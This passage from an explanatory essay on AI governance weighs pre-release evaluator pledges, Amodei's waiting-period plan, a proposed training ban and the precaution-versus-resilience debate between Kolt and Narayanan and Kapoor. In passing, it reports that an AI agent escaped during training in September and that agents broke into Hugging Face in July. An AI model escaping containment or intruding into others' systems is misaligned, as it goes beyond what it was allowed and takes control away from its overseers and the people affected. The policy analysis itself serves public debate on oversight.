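The accord's pledge on evaluators requires the least. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI says its four agreements meet the pledge, although they don't meet Altman's own promise. Under a pledge like this, an outside evaluator can learn of an unexpected result, but the company still decides what to do about it. President Trump has shown little interest in going further, telling reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

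Amodei's plan rests on the view, also expressed in his earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI moves much faster than government. Using a power to block risky training requires some evidence of risk before the run, and there may be none for a new kind of ability. The waiting period suits this problem better because it gives people time to examine a model that already exists.

Testers would probably need no more than the 60 to 90 days to discover an ability that appears in ordinary use. They could easily miss one that needs a new technique to bring it out, since about 20 months passed between the release of GPT-3 and the paper on chain-of-thought prompting. The wait also begins too late to protect against harm during training, which is when the September agent escaped. The plan would depend on containment and on the evaluators inside the company to protect against that harm.

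The proposed ban doesn't require anyone to forecast when a dangerous ability will appear. If an unexpected ability could cause irreversible harm within hours, stopping beforehand may be the only approach that works. But Congress would have to define the forbidden traits in advance, and a developer might learn only after training that its model has one. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. A broad pause avoids the problem of definition by stopping harmless runs as well, and the resulting losses grow with every year in which the feared system would not have appeared anyway.

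David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules for their own benefit, Axios reported in December. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a new competitor. It could also gain if the government delayed a rival. But the plan would restrict Anthropic's own training too, and a company can benefit from a rule that the public also needs. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by exempting small runs and giving companies no say in who evaluates them.

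Sacks's charge doesn't depend on how quickly AI could cause harm, but it justifies having no such rules at all only if that harm would be slow enough for the government to respond afterwards.

### Precaution or resilience

The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) that governments should prepare for rare but very severe outcomes from AI, as they should for pandemics and financial crises. On this view, uncertainty about a model's abilities is a reason to act early. Kolt doesn't expect the market to prepare for these outcomes, because when harm from an AI system spreads across society, most of it falls on people outside the company that built the system.

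In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They prefer to build resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Better cyber defences, incident reporting and whistleblower protection would help even if forecasts are wrong. They think restricting who can develop AI could make things worse by concentrating it in a few companies whose failures would then affect everyone.

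Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI's large effects will arrive slowly, because organisations take years or decades to adopt a new technology and reorganise around it. That is a sensible assumption for most economic and social effects, and slow adoption leaves time to notice problems and respond. But the assumption fits the incidents of 2026 poorly. The July agents broke into Hugging Face before anyone had released or adopted the model, so slow adoption gave the company no protection. The damage in these incidents was limited, however, and people recovered from it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope.

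Kolt's approach of preparing for severe harm makes most sense when the harm would be too fast or too permanent to fix afterwards, but a government has to decide which rare disasters to prepare for. If nobody can say in advance which AI ability will be dangerous, much of the useful preparation is general, such as monitoring, emergency plans and stronger defences. Narayanan and Kapoor would also support most of these measures.

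The main disagreement is over whether to delay training. Suppose a catastrophe would do 10,000 times as much harm as a 90-day delay. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.01 percentage points, a change too small for any test or forecast to measure. Someone who thinks like Kolt can reply that the delay is a worthwhile precaution on almost any plausible estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates of catastrophic AI risk too unreliable to base policy on. The same arithmetic would also justify an endless series of delays, each for a danger nobody had measured.
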